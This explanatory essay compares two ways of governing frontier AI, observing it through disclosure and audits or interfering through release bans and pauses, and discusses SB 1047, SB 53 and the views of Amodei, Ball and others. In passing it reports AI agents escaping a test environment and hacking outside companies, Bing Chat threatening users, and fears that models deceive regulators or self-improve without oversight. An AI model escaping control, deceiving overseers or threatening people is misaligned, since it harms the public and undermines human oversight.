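# Whether to interfere with AI development or rely on transparency and observation

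## What it means to observe AI development and what it means to interfere

Broadly, governments and AI companies can manage dangerous AI either by watching it closely or by interfering with its development. For example, a company's tests before release might show that its new model can break into well-defended computer systems. The government could require the company to publish the results so that banks, hospitals and software makers can prepare, but let the company decide whether to release the model. Or it could interfere by forbidding the release until the company has dealt with the problem.

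On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the news pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry.

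The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Few organisations can build one. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce. A developer trains the model with a great deal of computing power ("compute" for short), refines it, tests it, often uses it internally, and then releases it. Outsiders can observe or interfere at any of these steps.

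Observation here means any measure that produces knowledge about AI systems and their developers without restricting what the developers build or release. Intervention, or interference, means any measure that changes what developers build, when they build it, or who builds it.

### A scale of measures

The measures under discussion run from light to heavy roughly like this:

1. Voluntary disclosure: a company publishes what it chooses about its models and its safety procedures, and it can stop whenever it likes. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues count, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.
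2. Transparency law: a legislature makes developers publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, but sets no limits on the models.
3. Incident reporting: a developer must tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong, for instance when a model has escaped its control. This duty usually forms part of a transparency law, though it could stand alone.
4. Outside audit: an independent body checks the developer's tests, or checks whether the developer has kept to its own rules.
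5. Embedded evaluators: outside assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's, so they can see models that the public has not met and may never meet.
6. Power to block a release: an authority can forbid a developer to put a model on the market, or order it withdrawn.
7. Waiting periods: the law fixes a minimum time between two steps, for instance between finishing a model and using it to help build the next one. The clock runs whether or not anybody has found a fault.
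8. Caps on computing power for research: a government, or an agreement among companies, limits how much compute developers may spend on training and experiments. Capabilities go on growing, only more slowly, which is what people now mean by "pacing".
9. Pause: developers stop training or deploying more capable models for a time.
10. Ban: the law prohibits a kind of AI outright. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that would far outdo people at nearly every mental task. Even that prohibition had an exit. It would lift once there was broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely, and strong public support.

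The order is approximate. A two-week waiting period may burden a developer less than a year-long audit, and a pause with no agreed way to end it could become a ban.

### Where observation ends

Observation can include embedding evaluators with a developer, but it becomes interference once someone has the power to block the developer. To classify a particular law, it helps to ask what a developer may do after a bad result.

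Two California bills by State Senator Scott Wiener illustrate the difference between interfering with AI development and observing it. SB 1047, from 2024, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53, from 2025, is a transparency law. Under the version that California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that July in *SB 53* (2025), a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk from the release would have had to publish its reasoning. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, whereas the committee's amendments to SB 53 would have required them to disclose whether they could.

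Observation still has effects. Published test results can embarrass a company, alert its customers or give a court evidence. A transparency law can go a little further and make limits that developers set for themselves legally binding. The final text of SB 53 requires the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that promises not to release a model above some danger threshold takes on a legal duty. But the company may rewrite that promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its September analysis.

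Audits are hard to classify because the same audit can serve as observation or interference. SB 1047 provided for a yearly independent audit of compliance with the bill, including its prohibition on unreasonably risky releases, so a bad audit would have been evidence of a breach. The July version of SB 53 also had a yearly audit, starting in 2030, but the auditor would only have checked whether developers followed their own protocols. By September, legislators had cut that audit to meet opponents' concerns. Timing also matters, because an audit that must be finished before release delays the release whatever the auditor finds, which gives a slow auditor some of the power of a regulator.

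Embedded evaluators come even closer to intervening. Someone who reads a finished report learns about a model after the company has spent the money, but an embedded evaluator can learn about it halfway through training, when the company could still change course, and can see how staff use it internally before any release. An evaluator who can only write reports is still observing, though in a way that makes intervention much quicker to carry out. It becomes intervention if the company needs the evaluator's approval to proceed. Proposals for "evaluators inside the labs" are therefore ambiguous unless they specify whether that approval is required.

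Rules about compute are similarly easy to confuse. SB 53's publication requirements apply to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but the law does not cap how much compute they can use. Restrictions on exporting advanced chips count as intervention here because they change who can build frontier models, although they look like a background measure and some people list them beside transparency.

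### Needing evidence and having enough of it

People often argue that good intervention in AI development needs observation, and then conclude that observation is enough for now, which is a separate claim.

Hardly anybody disputes the need for observation. The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), also asked for governments to track highly capable systems and large pools of compute, and for a robust auditing system. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, rejected the bill in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) but insisted that state regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Those who do dispute the need for observation are mostly pessimists. *Pause For Thought* (2023), an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about a debate over pausing AI, describes the view that advanced systems may deceive their regulators, or may be dangerous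 even inside a walled-off test environment. Somebody who believes this has little use for more testing and may see a total stop as the only option.

A person can want as much evidence as possible about AI development without accepting the much stronger claim that observation is enough for now. That claim depends on evidence arriving before the harm does, and on governments still being able to act when the evidence arrives.

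Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has changed his mind about whether observation is enough, though not about its value. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons or act harmfully on its own. It was less clear what form the risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. He judged that rules written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers, so he favoured transparency, expecting the evidence it produced to guide later and better-aimed laws. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived and that testing and disclosure were no longer enough by themselves. He now proposes binding regulation that still starts from compulsory testing by outsiders.

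### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". The capabilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act early, they may introduce ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society unprotected in the meantime.

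The wording has changed between editions. The first edition, from 2025, which the Californian committee quoted in its July analysis, warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, and that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities advanced suddenly. The 2026 edition instead warns that early measures could become fixed, and its summary of the dilemma describes waiting as leaving society vulnerable. The two statements are compatible and neither edition makes policy recommendations, so the new wording is not evidence of a change of position. But people who read different editions may disagree about whether acting too early or waiting too long is the mistake that can't be reversed.

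The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media and of weaknesses in cybersecurity, but for dangers that may come with future capabilities they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Companies have already had to make release decisions without conclusive evidence of either danger or safety. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, but released them with extra safeguards.

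The evidence dilemma can make the choice look starker than it is. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), technology governance professors Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that the contrast between bad early rules and dangerous inaction is a fallacy, because legislators can revise a rule when they know more. They add that waiting is itself a decision with consequences, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before anybody starts to clean up. They acknowledge that revision is difficult because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist after the evidence has changed. In their example, the European Commission announced that it would revise the European Union's AI Act before the act had fully come into force. This shows that rules can change fast, but observers attributed the change to American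 pressure rather than to anything regulators had learned.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) explains the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if somebody knows that it has or will have those effects and it is possible to change the technology to avoid them. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

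His example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution, leaded petrol or the dependence of whole societies on driving. By the time everybody could see the problems, other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge's dilemma overlaps with the evidence dilemma but adds a second obstacle. Bengio and colleagues describe a shortage of evidence, which better observation eases. Collingridge also described how hard it is to change a technology once society depends on it, and observation alone does not solve that problem. A government could run an excellent system of disclosure and testing, learn exactly what is wrong, and find that hospitals, armies and most businesses already depend on the technology it wants to change. Decades passed between the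 arrival of the motor car and society's dependence on it, and Amodei fears that AI will not take that long. He writes that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre.

Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better would fail, and he favored decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its harm at little expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open and managing how far a technology becomes entrenched, which is close to what decision theorists call option value.

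Croy objects that the remedy itself depends on prediction. Staying able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge claimed, nobody can have that idea. In 1908, for example, nobody could have said how much to spend on monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy's solution is to treat ignorance as a matter of degree. Most technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor already beyond control, and for these he thinks it makes sense to keep some correctable options among those under development, without requiring every option to be correctable.

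That seems a fair description of AI in 2026, when developers and governments know a good deal about some dangers and very little about others. It also explains why both sides can appeal to Collingridge. Those who want to delay rules can point to how little is known early in a technology's development, while those who want rules now can point to how hard the technology is to change once it is entrenched. His own test is which mistake would be easier to find and undo, an unnecessary rule or an unrestrained model. That test doesn't favour either side in advance, and people who accept the rest of his argument can still disagree about the answer.

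### From the pause letter to the turn of 2026

People called for interference in AI development before most of the work of observing it had been done. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked every AI lab for a pause of six months or more in training any model stronger than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Other AI work could continue. To support their demand, the signatories cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important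 to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the compute used to create them. They wrote that this point had already arrived.

The labs did not pause, and the six-month proposal kept few defenders, even among those who feared AI most. *Pause For Thought* reports that when a group of forecasters and campaigners debated the idea later that year, the organisers could not find one participant to argue for it. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, so the pause would have stopped very little. Some participants preferred a short pause timed to come just before dangerous systems appear, others a pause lasting until a regulator is in place, and others a complete stop. People have used "pause" for all of these ever since, so two people who both support "a pause" may want quite different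 things.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a release prohibition, audits and a new state board to oversee frontier models. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The veto was partly a decision to wait for evidence, which is how people often remember it. Newsom objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". But he spent much of his message arguing that the bill targeted the wrong thing. It covered the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. That is a reason to write a different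 rule, and Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Senator Wiener's office answered that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

States turned to transparency laws instead. Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 put its recommendations into law that year. New York's RAISE Act followed, and Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Anthropic backed all three. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* shows that Amodei was still asking for transparency rules in January 2026, along with chip export controls and more safety research.

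The mood changed within about four months. On 4 June, after the Mythos announcement in April, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. It also disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching recursive self-improvement, the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In an essay the same month, Amodei asked for a government power to block or reverse releases. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies.

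A week later, employees of leading AI companies released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them had signed by the following day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Its wording is more careful than some of the coverage suggested. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin. OpenAI backed the effort as a company, and its statement also placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

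### Three positions

People who would observe first want governments to collect evidence through disclosure, incident reports and outside testing, and to impose binding limits only once the evidence shows which ones would work. Supporters of immediate interference believe that the evidence already justifies binding limits, and that a government that waits for more may lose the chance to impose them. People who would prepare to act want governments to build the legal powers and technical tools in advance, and to state which findings or events would trigger which restrictions.

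The employees' statement belongs mostly with preparation, though it doesn't include a trigger. Amodei's June essay is harder to classify. He wants a power to block releases introduced now, to cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would hold off on harsher measures until AI looks more like weapons-grade nuclear material than like an aeroplane, which a regulator can test and certify.

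## The case for observing first

Many people who want to observe AI before restricting it think it is dangerous. Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90% and called the use of AI in bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously". He still opposes most proposals to regulate AI, because he thinks nobody understands the technology well enough yet and that bad early rules could be hard to remove.

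Ball's view overlaps with Anthropic's view before 2026 and with that of a group of academics who expect society to adapt to AI. Between them, they argue that early rules miss the real dangers and then stay in force, that regulators know less than developers and users, that disclosure produces the evidence later rules need, and that society can absorb many harms without controlling AI at its source.

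### Rules written before a risk takes shape

Anthropic had already tried to write rules for future AI systems in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety requirements for its own models. Amodei writes that when the company fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He says this has happened several times. The 95% is probably an impression rather than a measurement, and an AI company has an interest in light rules. But few organisations have tried to write safety rules for models that do not exist yet, so Anthropic's experience is some evidence. Anthropic could also revise its policy once it noticed the problem, which is much harder for a legislature.

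Ball worries that a legislature's early mistakes will be hard to undo. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast, meaning that early rules shape which choices remain practical later. His example is open-source AI, meaning models that anybody can download and run. If the real danger turned out to be a few AI companies becoming overwhelmingly rich and powerful, widely available open models might be the best protection, but a law written to prevent rogue AI could have made them impractical. Ball doesn't claim to know that this will happen. He says he is willing to entertain the idea that open-source AI is terrible, and that nobody can yet tell whether AI companies will come to resemble utilities or Standard Oil. He fears that ambitious rules written amid this uncertainty could "bring about the world that we do not want".

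Compute thresholds show how quickly a rule can go out of date. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, no research linked that number to catastrophic danger. The bill's supporters meant the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasoned at length before it answered. Its performance depended partly on how much computing power it used while reasoning, which a training threshold does not measure. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

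This is good evidence that a technical threshold can become outdated, but weaker evidence for delaying regulation, because Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a better threshold as the remedy.

### What regulators do not know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people in it, so no central authority can gather it all. Amodei cites Hayek's point among the reasons for caution about regulation. Regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and their rules can then be burdensome and ineffective. In AI, developers know how they train and test their models, and users know what they do with them, but a regulator starts out knowing little of either.

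Ball applies this to specific rules in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He notes that the United States had no safety or security standards for frontier models, no cybersecurity rules for the companies that build them, and no testing requirements for AI systems that other AI systems had helped to engineer. He thinks these things matter, but he opposed imposing any such standards then because he doubted that officials could design even one of them well and thought an attempt would probably make the companies' safety practices worse. He also expected more advanced AI to change what standards could achieve and what people would want from them, so standards from early 2026 might soon look as dated as the threshold in SB 1047.

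Even a rule as simple as a compute threshold raises questions that a legislator would struggle to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data. When a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after its release, does all its later use count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, should the law cover a new model that uses the design but needs far less compute? Each question has many possible answers, and different states could choose different ones. Companies could then arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

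Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. A law might apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. American regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a manufacturer doesn't usually make a drug more dangerous by changing how it works once it is on the market. They supervise banks as institutions, since a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. An employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems, a foreign government might steal its methods, or hundreds of small models might do together what none could do alone. Regulating one model at a time would miss all of these risks. Legislators can also follow a company's spending more easily than the technical details of its models.

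This approach also avoids a perverse incentive. If the law applied only to models proven to have dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

But regulating developers does not settle what regulators should require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach would work with light or strict requirements, and they don't choose between them. They think reducing uncertainty about the risks is one of the main tasks of regulation, and arguably the main one for now. The argument from ignorance is therefore strongest against detailed technical standards. Its implications are less clear for a simple power to stop a release, which needs less technical detail but can still go wrong. In 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours the company had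 disabled both models for every customer, as Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts.

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

Anthropic supported transparency laws because a government can make developers share information that they have and regulators need. Amodei gives a political reason as well. In earlier years, most policymakers and companies could not be persuaded that anything but a laissez-faire approach made sense. He writes that transparency laws and the other measures Anthropic supported "have felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's former position is therefore a weaker endorsement of observation than it may seem, because the company was partly settling for what it could get. It also supported export controls on advanced chips, which go beyond observation.

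Ball had opposed SB 1047, but the new reasoning models impressed him and he backed SB 53, a transparency law, the following year. He particularly values that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), he predicts that AI research will be automated "almost entirely behind closed doors". Without a disclosure rule, the public might learn little about what he considers one of the most important events in the history of AI.

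Critics complain that these laws let companies choose their own safeguards. Ball regards this as partly a strength, since nobody knows which safeguards are best. He takes more seriously the complaint that nobody checks whether companies follow the procedures they publish. He compares this to Walmart having to publish its accounts in a world without auditors, where the public would have no reason to trust the numbers. The lack of a trusted checker became a problem in February 2026, when OpenAI released its first model since SB 53's disclosure rules took effect. Within 24 hours, an AI safety organisation called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law, and there was no trusted body to settle the dispute.

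Ball therefore wants independent private organisations, with federal oversight, to verify AI companies' safety claims. He notes that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average. He also warns that the industry could capture the verifiers, that the work could become a box-ticking exercise, or that the cost could keep new companies out. Ball discloses that he advises a startup that works on AI insurance and owns a little of its equity. This gives him a small financial interest in the proposal, because insurers might also require such checks.

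Governments can produce evidence in other ways. They can encourage outsiders to test models before release and to state who paid them and how much access they had. They can collect reports of harm after release, as the American government does for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They can also protect researchers who get around a model's safeguards to measure how easily criminals could misuse it. Companies' terms of service usually forbid this, so researchers risk losing access or being sued. Much of what companies disclose should go to the public as well as to officials, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the ones who discover harms.

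Observing first takes time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that Amodei recommended starting with transparency while also predicting "powerful AI" within one or two years. A government could easily take longer than that to pass a disclosure law, collect evidence and then write binding rules. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei was calling for developers to slow down. The objection about time is weaker against someone who expects AI to change society more slowly.

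### Absorbing harm instead of preventing it at the source

Ball's approach to bioweapons illustrates resilience. He says governments rarely find complete solutions to such threats and usually rely on several that work 95% of the time. Under his approach, most AI developers would adopt cheap safeguards, intelligence agencies would look for people planning attacks, companies that make DNA to order would check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health authorities would watch for outbreaks. Ball admits that each of these measures can fail. For example, if companies screened only orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), an attacker could buy pieces of 49 from different suppliers and join them together. But he thinks that ensuring nobody could ever build a dangerous open-source model would require "massive government intrusion into private life".

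Several imperfect layers of defense can together provide strong protection. If three layers each stopped 95% of attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in 8,000 would get through. But the failures might well be related, since an AI system that could help somebody evade DNA screening might also help them avoid the police. Amodei adds that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, and that the worst biological catastrophe could be much more severe than a cyberattack. The argument for relying on resilience is more convincing where society can survive the first failures and learn from them.

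*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) contains the most developed version of the resilience argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI could be transformative and still be "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. In November 2026 they and Bommasani announced a research organisation built on a similar outlook. The three expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it risky to rely on controlling the models themselves. They therefore want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central.

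They object to treating a slowdown in AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe, though they accept that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time. They also favour some changes in institutions. They want regulators to find faster ways to test new medicines, and they criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues also concede that recursive self-improvement, which many forecasts of explosive progress depend on, is a possibility to take seriously, and they want early warning of it. But they doubt how other researchers measure progress towards it. Most tests give AI systems tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their own first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. Kapoor and colleagues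 plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve, which is sensible because a result like this can go out of date within months.

Their argument depends on harm spreading through society about as slowly as benefits do. That is plausible for some harms, such as job losses, which may come gradually because employers take time to reorganise work. But a criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without the approval, training and new procedures that the hospital needs before AI can improve its care. If AI systems began to automate AI research, attackers could gain new abilities faster than hospitals could improve their defences. That is a good reason to measure recursive self-improvement carefully, and possibly also a reason to have a way of slowing it.

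### When the evidence is biased

Waiting for evidence is less attractive if the evidence is likely to be misleading. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that good policy needs evidence, but argue that demanding too much before acting can make evidence harder to get. They also describe six biases in what researchers and policymakers currently know.

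Observation is limited by what companies and researchers can see. In February 2023 Microsoft's AI browsing assistant, Bing Chat, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily detect whether a model insults an ethnic group, but a model that passes that test may still describe the group in subtly prejudiced ways. And there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings.

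Other biases come from who does the research. A handful of countries produce most AI technology, and Western researchers who study unfairness may think of race and gender but overlook caste in India. Casper and colleagues also cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers, which found that their authors wrote far more about performance than about users' rights or ethics. AI companies do or fund much of the research that regulators would rely on. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

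Casper and colleagues compare this to the campaigns of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. They single out a 2024 article by 17 researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, because it did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies. They also complain that its goals, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for anyone to know when governments had met them.

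The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it does not show that a particular call for evidence is wrong. Tobacco companies denied harms that scientists had already found, whereas some of the dangers of AI are uncertain. The biases also don't all run in one direction, since AI companies have reasons both to hide embarrassing failures and to exaggerate how powerful their products are.

### Substantive and process regulation

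Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. The paper accepts that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But it argues that the less people know about a risk, the more they need process rules that make developers investigate and report it.

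Suppose a regulator sets a compute threshold in the wrong place. If the threshold decides which models companies may release, the mistake could block a harmless product or let a dangerous one through. If it decides only which companies must register their models with the government, setting it too low usually just creates some extra paperwork. SB 53 uses the same threshold as SB 1047 did, but it mostly requires disclosure, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticisms matter less there. They still matter somewhat, because a dangerous model below the threshold may go unreported.

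Even if companies study their own risks, they may avoid writing down what they find, as Casper and colleagues explain. Lawyers advise them that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help persuade a jury against them. A company that records no dangers may therefore be safer in court than one that records them carefully. A legal duty to document risks changes that, particularly if courts can compare one developer's records with another's.

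Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that governments could adopt without first deciding which AI risks are most serious. Developers would register frontier models, commission outside risk assessments, report serious incidents, and document their security measures and how much computing power they use. Governments would set up expert institutes and protect whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of the 15, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety. They answer the complaint that these measures would burden developers by noting that the leading companies had already promised to take some of the most demanding ones.

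Almost all of the 15 measures count as observation. Labelling AI-generated content is an exception, since it changes what developers release. But process regulation also includes measures that are not on the list, such as SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which would have limited how developers work and was an intervention. Letting courts compare developers' records, which is on the list, would have more effect than it may appear to, because a company with weaker safeguards than its competitors could lose a lawsuit over them. Over time, the most careful developers would in effect set a standard for the rest.

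Casper and colleagues' account of bias also supports more than the measures they propose. If companies hide failures and the worst disasters come without precedent, then a lack of evidence of harm is less reassuring than it looks. That weakens the case for postponing substantive rules as well as the case against disclosure. But it does not show which substantive rules would work, and Anthropic's experience with its own policy suggests that choosing them well is difficult. The paper is best read as a strong argument for compulsory observation and a warning against treating the absence of evidence as a reason never to go further. Casper and colleagues seem comfortable with going further. They answer the objection that disclosure could lead to stricter rules by saying this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers.

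### Transparency laws or no new rules

People who call for "evidence-based" AI policy may want either compulsory disclosure or no new AI rules at all, so the phrase alone doesn't show which they support. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser whom Casper and colleagues also quote, called action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues argued more narrowly against one bill, SB 1047, telling Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Their opposition to that bill did not commit them to opposing a disclosure law.

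Supporters of transparency laws can agree with Casado that early rules often fail and that regulators know too little. They disagree with him about how regulators should learn more. Measuring the marginal risk of a new model requires access to the model, the developer's tests and information about how people use the model, and the developer controls most of that. If disclosure stays voluntary, the companies that might face regulation decide how much evidence for regulation the public sees. Opponents of any new law have other arguments, including the fear that large companies would capture regulators, the benefits that society could lose, and the idea that not passing a bill keeps a valuable option open. Ball's proposal has elements of both positions. He supports the disclosure laws, but the independent verification he wants to add could begin without any new law if insurers refused to cover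 AI companies that failed it.

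## The case for interfering now

Most people who want binding limits on AI now also want disclosure, testing and incident reports. They part from Ball and the others who would observe first over how long anyone can safely rely on those measures alone. Campaigners, forecasters and, since 2026, the heads of several AI companies have made the case for limits in different ways, but their versions share four premises and a conclusion:

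1. The capabilities of frontier models are growing faster than the safeguards that keep the models under control and prevent people from misusing them.
2. AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, so the gap will probably widen.
3. Competition prevents companies from slowing down alone.
4. Disclosure can reveal a danger, but it doesn't make any company stop.

Therefore governments should impose binding limits on AI development now.

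Supporters of the conclusion must also assume, though they often don't say so, that the limits a government could actually impose would do more good than harm. Ball could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because he doubts that officials know enough to write good rules.

### Who rejects which premise

To support the first premise, Amodei points to the incident in July when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he argues that more capable agents with equally bad goals could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident shows that agents able to break into companies had already escaped a leading developer's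 control, but it can't confirm his forecast.

President Trump rejects this premise outright. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also reject it, though they accept that capabilities are growing fast. They count society's own defences among the safeguards and think those can improve too.

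The second premise is much of the reason for urgency, because if it were false, safety work might eventually catch up. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that the usual tests measure it well. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the companies hold most of the evidence.

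The third premise contains two claims that people often conflate. The first is that a company that slows down loses customers and influence to rivals that don't. The second is that the least careful company can endanger everybody, however careful the rest are. Amodei relied on the second claim in November, when he warned that a single company breaking ranks would be enough to endanger everyone (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

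Anthropic's conduct weakens the commercial claim a little. The company delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model pursues the goals its developers intend. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on better ones. So a company can slow down slightly by itself, though we can't tell from these examples whether it could stop for a year and survive. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, doesn't accept competition as an excuse and wants AI companies to stop even if their rivals don't.

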